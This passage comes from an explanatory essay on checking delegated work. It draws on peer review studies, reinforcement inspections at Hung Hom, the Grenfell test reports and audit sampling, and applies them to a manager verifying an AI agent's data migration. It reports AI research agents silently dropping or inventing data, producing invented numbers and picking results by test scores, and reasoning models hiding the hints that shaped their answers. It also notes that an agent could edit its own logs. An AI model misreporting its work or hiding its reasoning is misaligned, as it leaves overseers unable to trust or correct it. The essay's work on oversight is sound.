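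With the tool, the beginners caught 86% of the incompletely reported items, while the journals' ordinary reviewers caught 20%. The beginners also raised more false alarms, wrongly faulting 39% of the adequately reported items, compared with 23% for the ordinary reviewers. The comparison somewhat overstates the tool's benefit, because nobody had asked the ordinary reviewers to comment on every item, and any problem they didn't mention counted as a miss. But requiring a comment on every item is also how the checklist helps.

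Some items were much easier to judge than others. In the training exercises, every answer on trial registration was right, but only 32% were fully right on participant flow, the account of how many patients entered, dropped out and remained. Judging whether an explanation is complete takes more knowledge than confirming that a registration number is there.

When journals email reviewers to remind them of checklist items, the emails probably have little or no effect on how complete the reports are. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, found this by combining two studies of 421 manuscripts. The COBPeer test used a different measure, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that reviewers had to answer each item in the tool, while the emails required no answers.

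Zubeldia and colleagues saw something similar with AI reviewers. The coding agent Claude Code could download the papers that a manuscript cited, but it never did. Another reviewer, Skepthical, was required to retrieve and read them. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the planted citation errors, while Claude Code found at most 27%. In machine learning, requiring this step made no clear difference, perhaps because the models had already learned the literature. A principal who wants an AI reviewer to perform a particular check should build it into the procedure, not just mention it in the instructions.

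For the migration, the contract could require the final report to state how many records the old system held, how many the new one holds, how many the scripts rejected and why, and which tests the contractor skipped. If the report never mentions 300 rejected accounts, even a careful reader probably won't notice the omission, but a blank next to "records rejected" is hard to overlook. The list only covers omissions that somebody anticipated, and after a six-week job there will be others.

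### How far the human and AI figures compare

Human reviewers found a quarter to a third of the major errors in the medical experiments, and the best AI systems found 71% to 81% of the planted errors in separate experiments. None of these researchers gave the same errors to both, so the gap doesn't measure how much better the AI systems are. The medical errors included flaws of design and interpretation that take judgment to recognize, while Zubeldia and colleagues chose errors that were objective and easy to locate. The human figures are also averages over hundreds of volunteers, while the AI figures are for the best system in each experiment. The worst system in Litvak's experiment caught 30%, about the same as the average BMJ reviewer.

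Human and AI results are more comparable for plain contradictions and wrong arithmetic. The more experienced and patient readers in Cole and colleagues' study found about a tenth of the discrepancies, while the best AI reviewers in astrophysics and machine learning found about nine tenths of the planted numerical errors. The papers and errors still differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. For this kind of checking, a manager would do well to start with a good AI reviewer.

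Human and AI reviewers can be compared more directly on false alarms, because Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected reviews from both for the same 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms. They considered 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer correct, and 79% of those from its worst. The three AI reviewers scored between 82% and 86%, so roughly one AI criticism in six was wrong or unclear.

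The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which let them pick their strongest. They used older models than the three that Zubeldia and colleagues compared. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised something no human reviewer had mentioned, and 82% of these were correct. The study has no figure for the errors that both the human and AI reviewers missed.

### What gets through

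In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that had escaped review. They built a checker on GPT-5 to find objective mistakes in formulas, calculations, figures and tables, and ran it on papers published at two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and in the journal TMLR. The average number of mistakes it reported per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. If that share holds for the 2025 NeurIPS papers, they contained an average of about five real mistakes each, plus any the checker missed.

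The count shows that a paper can pass review at a respected venue with several errors that a machine can find, and a principal should expect at least as many in an unreviewed report. Most of the mistakes were minor, however. The rise doesn't prove that reviewers have become less careful, since papers may have grown longer or more mathematical. The count also can't give a detection rate for the conferences' reviewers, because it leaves out the mistakes they caught before publication.

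Reviewers have less reason to assume good faith when an AI agent writes the report. A scientist who reports 200 patients has usually seen their records, and would risk a career by inventing them. An AI agent can produce a tidy table of results from a run that failed. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which four of seven manuscripts from automated research contained incorrect or invented numbers. In another test it cites, auditors looked for hidden faults in the methods of AI-run research. The cases were balanced, so guessing would score about 50%. Auditors were right 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone, and 81.5% of the time when they also had records of how the work was done.

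A manager who used an AI agent for a migration can still treat the agent's report as a list of claims to check. If the agent reports that the new system holds 212,000 customer records, the manager can count them. If the reported number is wrong, the manager has good reason to distrust the figures that are harder to check.

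## Inspecting work before it is covered up: construction and process records

The manager can count the customer records in the new system, but inspecting that system won't reveal some faults. If a script merged two different people named Maria Lopez into one customer and deleted the original records, the new database would look fine, and only someone who had seen the old data could spot the error. Builders face this problem all the time because each stage of construction covers the one before it.

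In reinforced concrete, for example, steel bars carry the tension because concrete resists crushing well but cracks when stretched. A balcony's main bars belong near the top of the slab, the side that stretches. If workers trample them down before the pour, the finished balcony looks sound and may stand for years before it falls. Scanners can locate bars close to the surface but are less reliable for deeper layers, and an engineer has to break the concrete open to check bars that scanners can't locate. Builders therefore inspect the steel before the pour and keep evidence of what they saw.

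### One concrete pour

For a floor slab in an office building, the structural engineer's drawings specify the diameter, spacing and overlap of the reinforcing bars, and how much concrete must cover them to protect them from water and fire. The steel arrives with a mill certificate that gives the measured strength of the batch, and tags on the bundles link them to the certificate. Workers lay and tie the bars, the contractor's foreman checks them, and the contractor then calls in the engineer's inspector.

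This inspection is a hold point, so the pour may not start until the inspector approves the steel, and nobody can repeat the inspection after the pour starts. The inspector measures the bars against the drawings, checks that they are clean and firmly supported, takes photographs and signs a form.

The pour itself may be a witness point, which means the contractor has to tell the inspector when it will happen, but the work goes ahead if the inspector doesn't come. This is reasonable because the pour leaves other evidence. Each truck brings a ticket listing the concrete mix and the loading time, and a technician fills cylindrical molds with samples of the wet concrete. A laboratory keeps the cylinders in standard conditions and usually crushes them after 28 days.

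The American Concrete Institute's building code, ACI 318, counts the average of at least two large cylinders, or three small ones, from the same sample as one strength test. If the specified strength is 5,000 pounds per square inch (psi) or less, the concrete is acceptable when it meets two conditions:

- every average of three consecutive tests is at least the specified strength
- no single test is more than 500 psi below it

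For a specified strength of 4,000 psi, tests of 4,300, 3,600 and 4,200 pass. Tests of 4,500, 3,400 and 4,400 have a higher average but fail, because 3,400 is 600 psi below the specified strength. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to aim above the specified strength. If a supplier's tests have a standard deviation of 500 psi, the concrete has to average about 4,670 psi to keep the chance of failing each condition at around 1%.

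After a serious failure, the engineer can have three cores drilled from the slab. The code accepts the concrete if the cores average at least 85% of the specified strength and none is below 75%. The code allows cores to be weaker because drilling damages them and concrete on a building site hardens in worse conditions than a cylinder in a laboratory.

The cylinder tests measure only the quality of the concrete when it arrived. They can't reveal air pockets around the steel bars, or even that half the bars are missing. The results also come four weeks after the pour, by which time the builders may have added several floors, so laboratories often crush an extra cylinder after seven days to get an early warning.

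### How much inspectors see

A signature at a hold point is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. The best measurements of how well inspectors examine structures come from finished bridges. For *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001), the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) had 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carry out ten tasks on seven bridges.

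In routine inspections, the inspectors rated the main parts of each bridge from 0 to 9. As a group, they gave each part four or five different ratings on average. FHWA estimated that 68% of ratings fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. If the average for a bridge deck is fair (5), some inspectors will call it serious (3) and others good (7).

The inspectors did worse when they had to find small defects. In one task, 44 of them used a lift to examine steel girders. Seven places on the welds looked cracked, and out of 304 chances to report one, the inspectors did so 12 times, or 3.9%. Later tests with dye and magnetic particles suggested that none was a real crack, but the inspectors couldn't have known that by looking and should have reported the marks for further testing. On another bridge, 3 of 42 inspectors found a crack that the researchers had implanted. Loose bolts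 were easier to find, but the inspectors still found only 24% of them.

Inspectors who found a suspicious weld had worked about 33 centimeters from the welds on average, while those who reported no defects had stayed nearly three meters away. In two places on the girders, the fabricator had welded a stiffening plate in the wrong position, removed it and fitted it nearby. One inspector noticed one of these repairs, and nobody noticed the other.

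A newer experiment used real fatigue cracks as well as artificial ones. *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) describes a frame that imitated a two-span bridge and had cracks from half an inch to more than five inches long. Inspectors looking from the ground found 4% of the cracks, though some were impossible to see from there. Up close, they found 11% of those in unpainted weathering steel, where rust had begun to hide them. On painted steel, the task took just over four hours on average, and the best of 30 inspectors found 60 of 70 cracks.

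Neither study tested inspections of reinforcement before a pour. Those should be easier than inspections for cracks, because the inspector has a drawing that shows how many bars to expect. Still, the bridge studies show how much inspections of the same structure can differ. A signature doesn't show whether the inspector looked from three meters away or from 33 centimeters, which is a good reason to ask for measurements and photographs as well.

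### Cut bars and missing forms at Hung Hom

Hung Hom is a railway station in Hong Kong that the rail operator MTR was extending, with Leighton as the main contractor. Steel bars connect the new platform slabs to thick concrete walls. Workers screw the bars' threaded ends into couplers, which are steel sleeves already set in the wall. In 2018, newspapers reported that workers had cut the threaded ends off some bars, so that they looked properly connected when they were not. Once the concrete was poured, nobody could see which bars had been cut.

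The Hong Kong government appointed a Commission of Inquiry, which completed an interim report in 2019 and a final one in 2020. The Commission found that workers had cut some bars, but it couldn't establish how many. Supervisors had found cut bars several times in 2015 and had them replaced. Only one discovery, of five bars, led to a formal report, so anyone who read the files later would have taken it for an isolated incident.

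Other records were missing or unreliable. MTR staff had filled in the checklists for the coupler inspections long after the inspections. Leighton had replaced the couplers at the top of one wall with continuous bars, and the drawings did not properly show the change. Many of the hold-point inspection forms for the tunnels and sidings next to the station did not exist. Engineers said they had inspected the steel and informally let the pours go ahead, meaning to do the paperwork later.

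The Commission accepted that most of these inspections had probably taken place. The engineers may well have done them carefully, but the principal had little more than their word for it. A hold point protects the principal only if the pour can't start without the inspection form.

An inspector could have checked a coupler in minutes before the concrete was poured. Afterward, MTR had to break open the slabs in selected places and use ultrasound to measure how far the bars reached into the couplers. In 2019 it estimated that roughly a third of the connections were substandard. The Commission still concluded that the station would be safe once MTR did some further work.

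Elsewhere on the project, water leaking through tunnel joints led engineers to a different fault. Some of Leighton's bars did not fit the couplers that a neighboring contractor had installed, because the threads were of different types. Leighton had to demolish the joints and rebuild them.

### Approvals and test reports at Grenfell Tower

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower with combustible insulation and with panels of polyethylene between two thin sheets of aluminum. An inspector on the site would have seen the aluminum, but would have needed the design, the product specifications and the results of fire tests to judge how the wall would behave in a fire.

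The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found failures in the approval of the design and the testing of the products. The local council's building control department, which checks construction work against the regulations, did not properly examine the cladding design. In July 2016 it issued a completion certificate for a building that did not comply. The firms that designed and built the refurbishment each thought someone else was responsible for ensuring the materials were safe. Many professionals on the project could have asked what the panels were made of and whether the wall was safe, but none pursued those questions to an answer.

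Even a conscientious inspector would have had misleading evidence. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had it tested in 2014 as part of a complete wall. Fire-resistant boards in critical positions helped the wall pass, but the test report left them out. According to the Inquiry, the testing laboratory was complicit. Arconic, which made the panels, knew from its own tests that they burned far more dangerously when folded into the box shape later used at Grenfell than when riveted flat, and concealed this from the market. Kingspan, whose insulation also went into the tower, relied for years on a 2005 test of one particular wall to sell its product for tall buildings in general.

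A fire test on a wall applies only to that exact wall, so a buyer needs a full description of what the laboratory burned. At Grenfell, the manufacturers influenced what buyers learned, so documents that looked like test records had become sales material.

Evidence made during the work can reveal what can't be seen in the finished product, provided that the hired party cannot write it at will. The concrete cylinders nearly meet this condition when an independent laboratory makes and crushes them and sends the results straight to the engineer. The results are weaker evidence if the contractor chooses which truck to sample or if they pass through the contractor's office. The checklists at Hung Hom failed because staff could complete them whenever they liked, and the Celotex report failed because the seller had influenced both the test and its description.

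### Opening the logs of AI research

AI agents that do scientific research provide a test of this idea outside construction. The final paper hides the agent's commands, code and discarded results, much as a finished building hides the work inside it. In an experiment mentioned in the last section, auditors were far better at judging such research with these records than without them. The experiment comes from *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), which first looks at what AI research systems do wrong.

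In one test, the systems Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 had to work out a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of colored shapes and rejects others, and then write a paper about their method. The problem was invented, so the underlying models could not have seen it in training. Both systems sometimes used only part of the data they had received, or made up new data, without mentioning it in the paper. In some runs this made the results look better than they should have.

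The systems also chose their results in a way that a reader could not detect. In machine learning, researchers are supposed to choose between methods using one part of the data and keep a separate test set for a single final measurement. If they try five methods on the test set and publish the best, luck inflates the published score. To check whether the AI systems did this, Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five candidate results and swapped the test scores so that the candidate that did best in development had the worst test score.

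Agent Laboratory's choice of the best candidate fell from 78.5% of cases to 43.5%, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate nearly half the time. Their choices would not have changed if they had ignored the test scores. The cause was a design fault that gives the test scores, along with everything else, to the step that picks the winner. A paper about the winning method gives no hint of the other four, much as a finished girder shows little sign that someone moved a plate.

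Luo and colleagues then had an AI model audit research projects for five kinds of fault. As the last section noted, its accuracy was 53.7% with only the papers and 81.5% with the full records. Together with the other reported scores, these figures imply that the auditor found roughly a third of the faults from the papers and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean projects. With the full records, it found nearly four fifths of the faults and wrongly flagged about a sixth of the clean projects.

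The experiment probably overstates somewhat how much logs help. The auditor had instructions describing each fault, and real auditors won't always know what to look for. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the faults by altering the code or records of otherwise normal projects, and those faults may have left no trace in the paper. But the records helped with all five kinds of fault, including the two in which none were planted. More importantly, neither system was trying to deceive anyone. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss faults that don't show up in the logs, and an agent that wanted to hide something would have a reason to keep it out of the logs.

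### What an agent's log contains

The manager could see from the log of the billing migration which tables the agent read, when it ran the merging script, what settings it used and which error messages came back. If the first run failed and the agent loosened the matching rule until the script finished, the log includes both attempts.

The agent's own summary is likely to be less complete. Baker, Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, note that such summaries omit failed attempts and silent changes to settings. They asked 30 agents to plan a repeat of the same published study of a bacterium and got 18 different procedures. When three agents carried out their plans on local machines, each departed from its own plan as it ran into problems, so a plan approved in advance would have been a poor guide to what they did. The three left 26 scripts with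 no record of versions. One agent compared its data with a reference genome that lacks a particular toxin gene, so it missed that gene's activity.

Logs have gaps too. If an agent runs a script that rejects 300 accounts without printing a message, the log contains only the command and perhaps the word "done". Long outputs may be cut short. When an agent hands part of the job to another agent, the second agent's actions may be in a different log or in none. A log can't show what a file contained before the agent overwrote it, unless somebody kept the old version. For a migration, the manager should therefore save a copy of the original data where the agent can't change it, and require every script to report how many records went in, came out and failed.

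Who controls the log matters as much as what it contains. An agent that can edit its own log is in the same position as the staff who filled in the checklists at Hung Hom. Even a commit history, the dated list of changes to a program's code, is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone with the right permissions can rewrite it. It is safest for the platform that runs the agent's commands to write the log and prevent the agent from altering it.

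Baker and colleagues use this kind of arrangement. Their agents do most of their work on Galaxy, a public platform for analyzing biological data, which stores the inputs, settings and results of every step on its own servers. A program called Orbit sits between the agent and its tools, and can check with Galaxy that a job has finished before letting the agent mark the step as complete. This works like an automatic hold point that no engineer can waive by phone. But the check only establishes that the job ran, and Baker and colleagues say their guarantees cover the record, not the science. They also built Orbit, so they have an interest in its success.

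Complete records of the inputs can expose a fault that rerunning the work would miss. Orbit repeated a published demonstration of another AI tool, which predicts the activity of genes in a mouse's brain. The publication cited a reference set of 5,613 cells, but the demonstration had used a tutorial file with only 1,000. Orbit reproduced the published predictions almost exactly from the smaller file, so a principal who checked only whether the result could be repeated would have missed the discrepancy. When Orbit used all 5,613 cells, the correlation between predicted and measured activity for the gene examined rose from 0.09 to 0.26.

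### The agent's reasons

Many AI agents also write out their reasoning as they work, and this text often ends up in the log. Like a process record, it is written at the time and not weeks later, but the agent decides what goes into it, as a contractor does with a site diary. The record that an agent compared all the balances is therefore the command that compared them, not the agent's claim to have done so.

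A principal can't assume that the reasons a model writes down are the real ones or that they are complete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both are old models by now, and newer ones may do better.

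The agent's reasoning is still worth reading. If the agent writes that the balance check keeps failing and that it will skip the check, the manager should take this seriously, because an agent has little to gain by inventing such an admission. The reasoning can also explain puzzling choices, such as why the agent treated two customers with different addresses as the same person. The manager can then check the explanation against the old data.

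Reassuring statements deserve less trust. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, which draws lessons from failed attempts at automated research, recommends basing evaluations on raw data and logs instead of a model's interpretation of them. An AI auditor should also cite the exact commands behind each finding so that a person can check a few. If the agent reports that all balances match, the manager can search the log for the query that compared them, see how many accounts it covered and read the result. If there is no such query, the manager should treat the comparison as not done and run it before accepting the work.

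## Sampling and levels of assurance in auditing

Searching an agent's log for one query takes minutes, but tracing what happened to each of 212,000 customers would take one person about nine years, at five minutes a customer. Financial auditors have the same problem, because a large company records more transactions in a year than anyone could trace back to invoices and bank statements. So auditors examine a small part of the records and draw a conclusion about the whole.

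### What an audit promises

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines the accounts that a company's managers prepared and gives an opinion on them. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2023), the Irish edition of a standard that auditors in many countries follow, requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. Reasonable assurance means high confidence, but not certainty.

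Auditors don't vouch for the company's future or how well it is run, and they aren't responsible for finding errors too small to matter. They have no legal power to search the company, and they may accept a document as genuine unless they have reason to doubt it. According to IAASA, a serious misstatement discovered later therefore doesn't by itself prove that the audit was faulty.

A misstatement is material if readers of the accounts might reasonably make a different economic decision because of it. Many accountants start from a rule of thumb that errors below 5% don't matter. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the US securities regulator, the SEC, accepts the rule only as a first step. In its example, errors overstate a company's profit by 4%, and the managers and the auditor conclude that nothing needs correcting. The SEC's staff reject this reasoning because a small error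 can still make a loss look like a profit, earn the managers a bonus or conceal something illegal.

Suppose a bank loan requires a company to make at least $10 million in annual profit. The company reports $10.1 million but has overstated its profit by $200,000. The error is about 2%, yet it hides a breach of the loan agreement. Managers who know their auditor ignores anything below 5% can also inflate profits by 4% on purpose.

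An error's size is an even worse guide to its materiality in software, where one wrong character can make a script bill every customer twice. For the migration, the manager would have to define materiality by consequences. They might tolerate a misspelled street name, but not a lost payment record or a customer seeing someone else's invoices.

### The audit risk model

To decide how much to check, auditors use a model that divides the risk of approving bad accounts into three parts. Inherent risk is the chance that a figure contains a material misstatement before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls, such as a second signature on large payments, fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it.

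audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

For example, an auditor might put the inherent risk of a revenue figure at 80% and the control risk at 50%. A material misstatement then has a 40% chance of reaching the auditor. To keep audit risk at 5%, detection risk can be no more than 5% ÷ 40% = 12.5%, so the auditor's tests need at least an 87.5% chance of catching the misstatement. If the company had no working controls, the tests would need a nearly 94% chance of catching it.

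When audit risk is 5%, the share of approved figures that are wrong can be higher. In this example, 60% of figures reach the auditor without a material misstatement, and another 5% contain one that the auditor misses. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, 5 of every 65 approved figures are wrong, or 7.7%.

Like the formula for defects that escape two checks, this multiplication assumes that the checks are independent. But an executive who overrides the company's controls and forges documents for the auditor defeats both the controls and the auditor's tests. The risk assessments used in the calculation are also, according to IAASA, matters of judgment that can't be measured precisely, and an auditor can reduce their work by assuming a lower inherent risk.

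### What a clean sample proves

If a share p of all items contains an error, a random item is correct with probability 1 − p. The chance that n random items are all correct is (1 − p)^n, so

chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of items contain errors, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. An auditor who checks 300 random items and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that records with an error rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most one time in twenty. In general, finding no errors in n random items supports an error rate below about 3/n at the same confidence.

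The table shows how many clean items it takes to support other claims.

| Error rate below | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The smallest of these samples, 45 items, is a standard size. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the handbook for auditors of US federal agencies, uses it to test whether employees follow a procedure. For this test, the tolerable error rate, which is the highest error rate the auditor is willing to leave undetected, is 5%.

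Auditors use the risk model to decide how much assurance their tests must provide. When GAO's auditors want 95% assurance overall and rely on detailed tests alone, those tests must provide 63% assurance where the risk of misstatement is low, 86% where it is moderate and 95% where it is high. By the formula, supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1% would take 99, 196 and 299 items respectively, all without errors, so a high-risk account needs about three times as much checking as a low-risk one.

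Population size has little effect on how likely a random sample is to catch errors. If 1% of records are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 4.5% chance of missing every error in a population of 6,000, and a 4.9% chance in a population of 212,000. GAO suggests adjusting the calculation for population size only when the sample exceeds about a tenth of the population.

Auditors who expect a few errors choose a larger sample in advance. GAO's table allows one error in 78 items and two in 105. An auditor who finds one error in a sample of 45 can't check 33 more and use the allowance for 78, because this gives records with too many errors a second chance to pass. With a true error rate of 5%, the chance of passing would rise from 10% to 14%. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) uses wider error bounds that hold after every item, so an auditor can keep checking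 until the evidence is strong enough.

Random sampling can show that errors are uncommon, but it is unlikely to find a single disastrous one unless it covers most of the work. Suppose an agent's log contains 6,000 commands, one of which deleted the only copy of some payment records. A random sample of 300 commands has a 5% chance of including that one. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the manager would have to read 5,700 commands.

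### How auditors aim their checks

Auditors often give large items a better chance of selection. In monetary-unit sampling, they draw individual dollars instead of invoices and check the invoice each dollar belongs to. If they draw one dollar in every $300,000, they are certain to check a $500,000 invoice, while a $1,000 invoice has a 1-in-300 chance.

Auditors use the same interval to calculate how much each error adds to the estimated misstatement. In GAO's example, the auditor finds a $50,000 error in a $500,000 item and a $100 error in a $1,000 item. The large item was certain to be in the sample, so its error counts as $50,000. The small item represents $300,000 of recorded value and is 10% wrong, so its error counts as $30,000. The estimated misstatement is therefore $80,000. The auditor adds an allowance for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, then compares the total with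 the tolerable amount.

This method is good at finding overstated amounts but poor at finding understated ones. The sample will almost never include an invoice recorded at $10 instead of $100,000, and it can't include one that nobody recorded. To look for missing sales, GAO's auditors start from an independent source, such as the log of goods shipped, and trace each shipment to the accounts. The manager should likewise draw some customers from the old database and look for them in the new one, because a sample from the new system can't include a customer lost in the migration.

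Auditors also pick items that look suspicious, such as transactions just before the end of the year. International standards require them to test journal entries, the individual postings that make up a company's books, because managers can use these entries to alter the results. The company ledgers in *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) contained between 3,461 and 279,975 postings. Auditors can examine only a few closely, so they usually filter the postings by risk criteria. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026) notes that these filters find only patterns auditors already know about and can produce many false alarms.

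Checking only suspicious items gives no reliable information about the rest, so auditors often combine the two approaches, checking every high-risk item and a random sample of the others. Sampling within a risky group also helps. If the migration merged 4,000 pairs of customer records, a random sample of 300 from all 212,000 customers would include only about six merged ones. If the manager instead sampled 300 of the 4,000 merges and found no errors, that would support the claim that fewer than 40 are wrong. At five minutes each, those 300 checks would take 25 hours, so the manager would need a colleague's help to finish in two days.

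Some checks don't need a sample. GAO gives the example of a company with an average debt of $1 billion and an interest rate of 8%. The auditor expects it to have paid $80 million in interest, but the accounts show $95 million. The company's managers have to explain the amount of the difference, not just say that rates and borrowing went up. For instance, they could show that the rate averaged 9% and that additional loans averaged $50 million, which accounts for $14.5 million of the difference. The auditor then checks those figures against the lenders' documents. Similarly, the manager could compare the first month's billing total with an estimate from last year's bills.

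### Testing the controls

Auditors can examine fewer transactions if the company's own controls work. For example, a company might require someone other than the buyer to approve every purchase. An auditor could select 45 purchases and check for the approvals. If all 45 are there, the auditor can assign a low control risk. If one is missing, GAO's rules allow a moderate rating. If two or more are missing, the auditor has to treat the control as ineffective and test the purchases more heavily.

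The test takes little work because an approval is easier to check than a purchase. At Hung Hom station, an auditor who asked for 45 hold-point forms from the tunnels and sidings would very likely have discovered that many did not exist, without breaking any concrete. But people can sign an approval without checking anything, and IAASA warns that employees can defeat a control by working together and that managers can override it.

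### How often audits fall short

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, inspects a selection of audits every year. In 2024 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest accounting firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

A serious deficiency means the auditor signed an opinion without enough suitable evidence. The accounts may still be correct, much as the steel at Hung Hom may have been sound where the inspection forms were missing. The PCAOB chooses many audits because they look risky, and its inspectors concentrate on the difficult parts of each, so the rate of serious deficiencies across all audits is probably lower. But inspectors don't examine the whole audit, so a clean inspection doesn't prove that the rest was adequate.

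These rates don't measure the share of misstatements that auditors catch, because the inspectors judge the evidence behind an opinion and don't count the errors left in the accounts. Still, the firms had trained staff, written standards and a regulator who might inspect their work, and even the largest fell short in one inspected audit out of five. A principal who receives an assurance of 95% should ask to see the tests behind it and ask who chose and paid the auditor.

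### Sampling the work of an AI agent

Random sampling works for AI agents as it does for human contractors, because it doesn't require trusting the worker. An agent can't take special care over 300 records before anyone has chosen them. The manager must draw the sample after delivery, from a complete list such as the saved copy of the old database. A list supplied by the agent might leave out the records it failed to migrate.

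The person checking the sample also has to recognize the errors in it. If a reviewer notices only half of the wrong merges, 300 apparently clean ones support an error rate below 2%, not 1%. The manager also can't use a sample from one run to judge other runs.

To learn how an agent usually behaves, a principal has to sample runs. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) applies the formula to AI research agents and calculates that it takes 90 independent runs without a given outcome to show, with 99% confidence, that the outcome occurs in fewer than 5% of runs. For a migration that takes days, 90 trial runs may be too expensive even for an agent. By the same formula, if each run has a 1% chance of a disastrous mistake, a company that runs the agent 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one.

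Tests of controls are harder to transfer to AI agents. Auditors assume that a procedure that worked in the sampled months worked the same way all year. An AI agent can change its approach between runs, and a new model or revised instruction can change it for every later run, so the old sample no longer shows how the agent works. Many controls also depend on two people with separate interests, but two copies of a model share the same flaws.

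Controls built into ordinary software are more dependable. If a database blocks the deletion of a record without a manager's approval, it will block every agent in the same way until someone changes the setting. A principal can test that restriction by trying to break it, and should trust it more than an instruction that the agent has followed 45 times.

### Checking everything by machine

When records are digital, a program can often check all of them. In minutes, a script could compare every balance in the old billing system with the matching balance in the new one, which removes sampling error. Auditors increasingly do this too. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), which sets out PCAOB rules on such tools, mentions auditors who match the quantity on every invoice with the quantity shipped.

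When the PCAOB consulted on these rules, some respondents asked whether a full match with no discrepancies would be enough evidence. The PCAOB declined to say that it would. Auditors may also need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' orders and payments, because the invoices and shipping records both come from the company and an employee who invents a sale can invent both. According to the SEC notice, inspectors have found auditors who failed to check whether company data was reliable, or to follow up properly on items their software had flagged.

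The manager's script has the same weakness. It does a full comparison, but it finds only the kinds of error that someone programmed it to look for. If the agent merged two people named Maria Lopez and added their balances together, the total will still match.

AI models can check things that simple scripts can't, such as whether two customer records describe the same person. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that extracts figures from whole sets of customer statements and reports discrepancies. The paper argues that this greatly reduces audit risk by eliminating sampling bias. But the checker can still misread a document or miss an error, and even a small error rate produces many mistakes over a large population.

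Suppose 1% of the 212,000 customer records are wrong, and an AI checker reads them all. It finds 70% of the errors, about the same share as the best AI reviewers found in scientific papers, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the correct records. It would catch 1,484 errors, miss 636 and raise about 1,050 false alarms. Someone would then have to check more than 2,500 flagged records, about two fifths of which are correct.

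*E-valuator* (2025) presents a statistical method that a principal can use to keep an AI verifier from flagging more than a chosen share of an agent's successful runs. Limiting these false alarms makes a warning more credible, but it doesn't guarantee a high detection rate, since a verifier that never flags anything also raises no false alarms.

Measuring the detection rate requires people, or other trustworthy checks, to examine some of the same work. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an AI judge's error rates can depend on the actions it is judging, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. It recommends checking a random sample in which every item has a known chance of selection. A manager who switches to a new agent should therefore measure the checker's detection rate again.

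*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) considers which decisions people should check when an AI system makes many of them and attaches a confidence score to each. It aims to keep the rate of undetected errors below a chosen limit with as few human checks as possible. People learn whether a decision was wrong only by checking it, so if they check only the decisions with low scores, they will miss the errors that sometimes occur in those with high scores.

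The manager should therefore also sample records that the AI checker passed. In the example, 636 errors remain among some 209,500 passed records, and a random sample of 300 has a 40% chance of containing none. A sample with no errors would support only the claim that the error rate is below 1%, which allows for about 2,100 wrong records. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, someone would have to check about 3,000 records without finding an error, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

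## Independence of the checker

The manager has two days, not 250 hours, so somebody else will have to do most of the checking. If a contractor did the migration, the contractor might offer a colleague to check it. The colleague may notice the wrong merges and keep quiet, because their firm gets its final payment only if the manager accepts the work. If an AI agent did the migration, the company that sells the agent might offer a second agent as a reviewer. Even if the second agent gains nothing by approving the wrong merges, it may approve them because it misreads the old data in the same way as the first.

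A checker can therefore be independent in two ways. It can be impartial, with no stake in the answer, and the defects it misses can be unrelated to the worker's mistakes and to what other checkers miss. An engineer who trained the contractor may be honest but still share the contractor's wrong idea of how the old system stored refunds. A rival firm that wants the next contract would probably look in different places, but it has a reason to exaggerate what it finds.

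### What correlated misses cost

Two checkers have correlated misses when they tend to overlook the same defects. Suppose again that a piece of work has 100 defects and two checks each find 40% of them. Between 20 and 60 defects can escape both checks, depending on how much their misses overlap. If both checks overlook the same 60 defects, the second adds nothing and all 60 escape. If their misses are unrelated, 36 escape. If the second check finds only defects that the first one missed, together they find 80 and 20 escape.

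A version of the formula that allows for this is

escaped defects = D × (1 − r1) × (1 − s)

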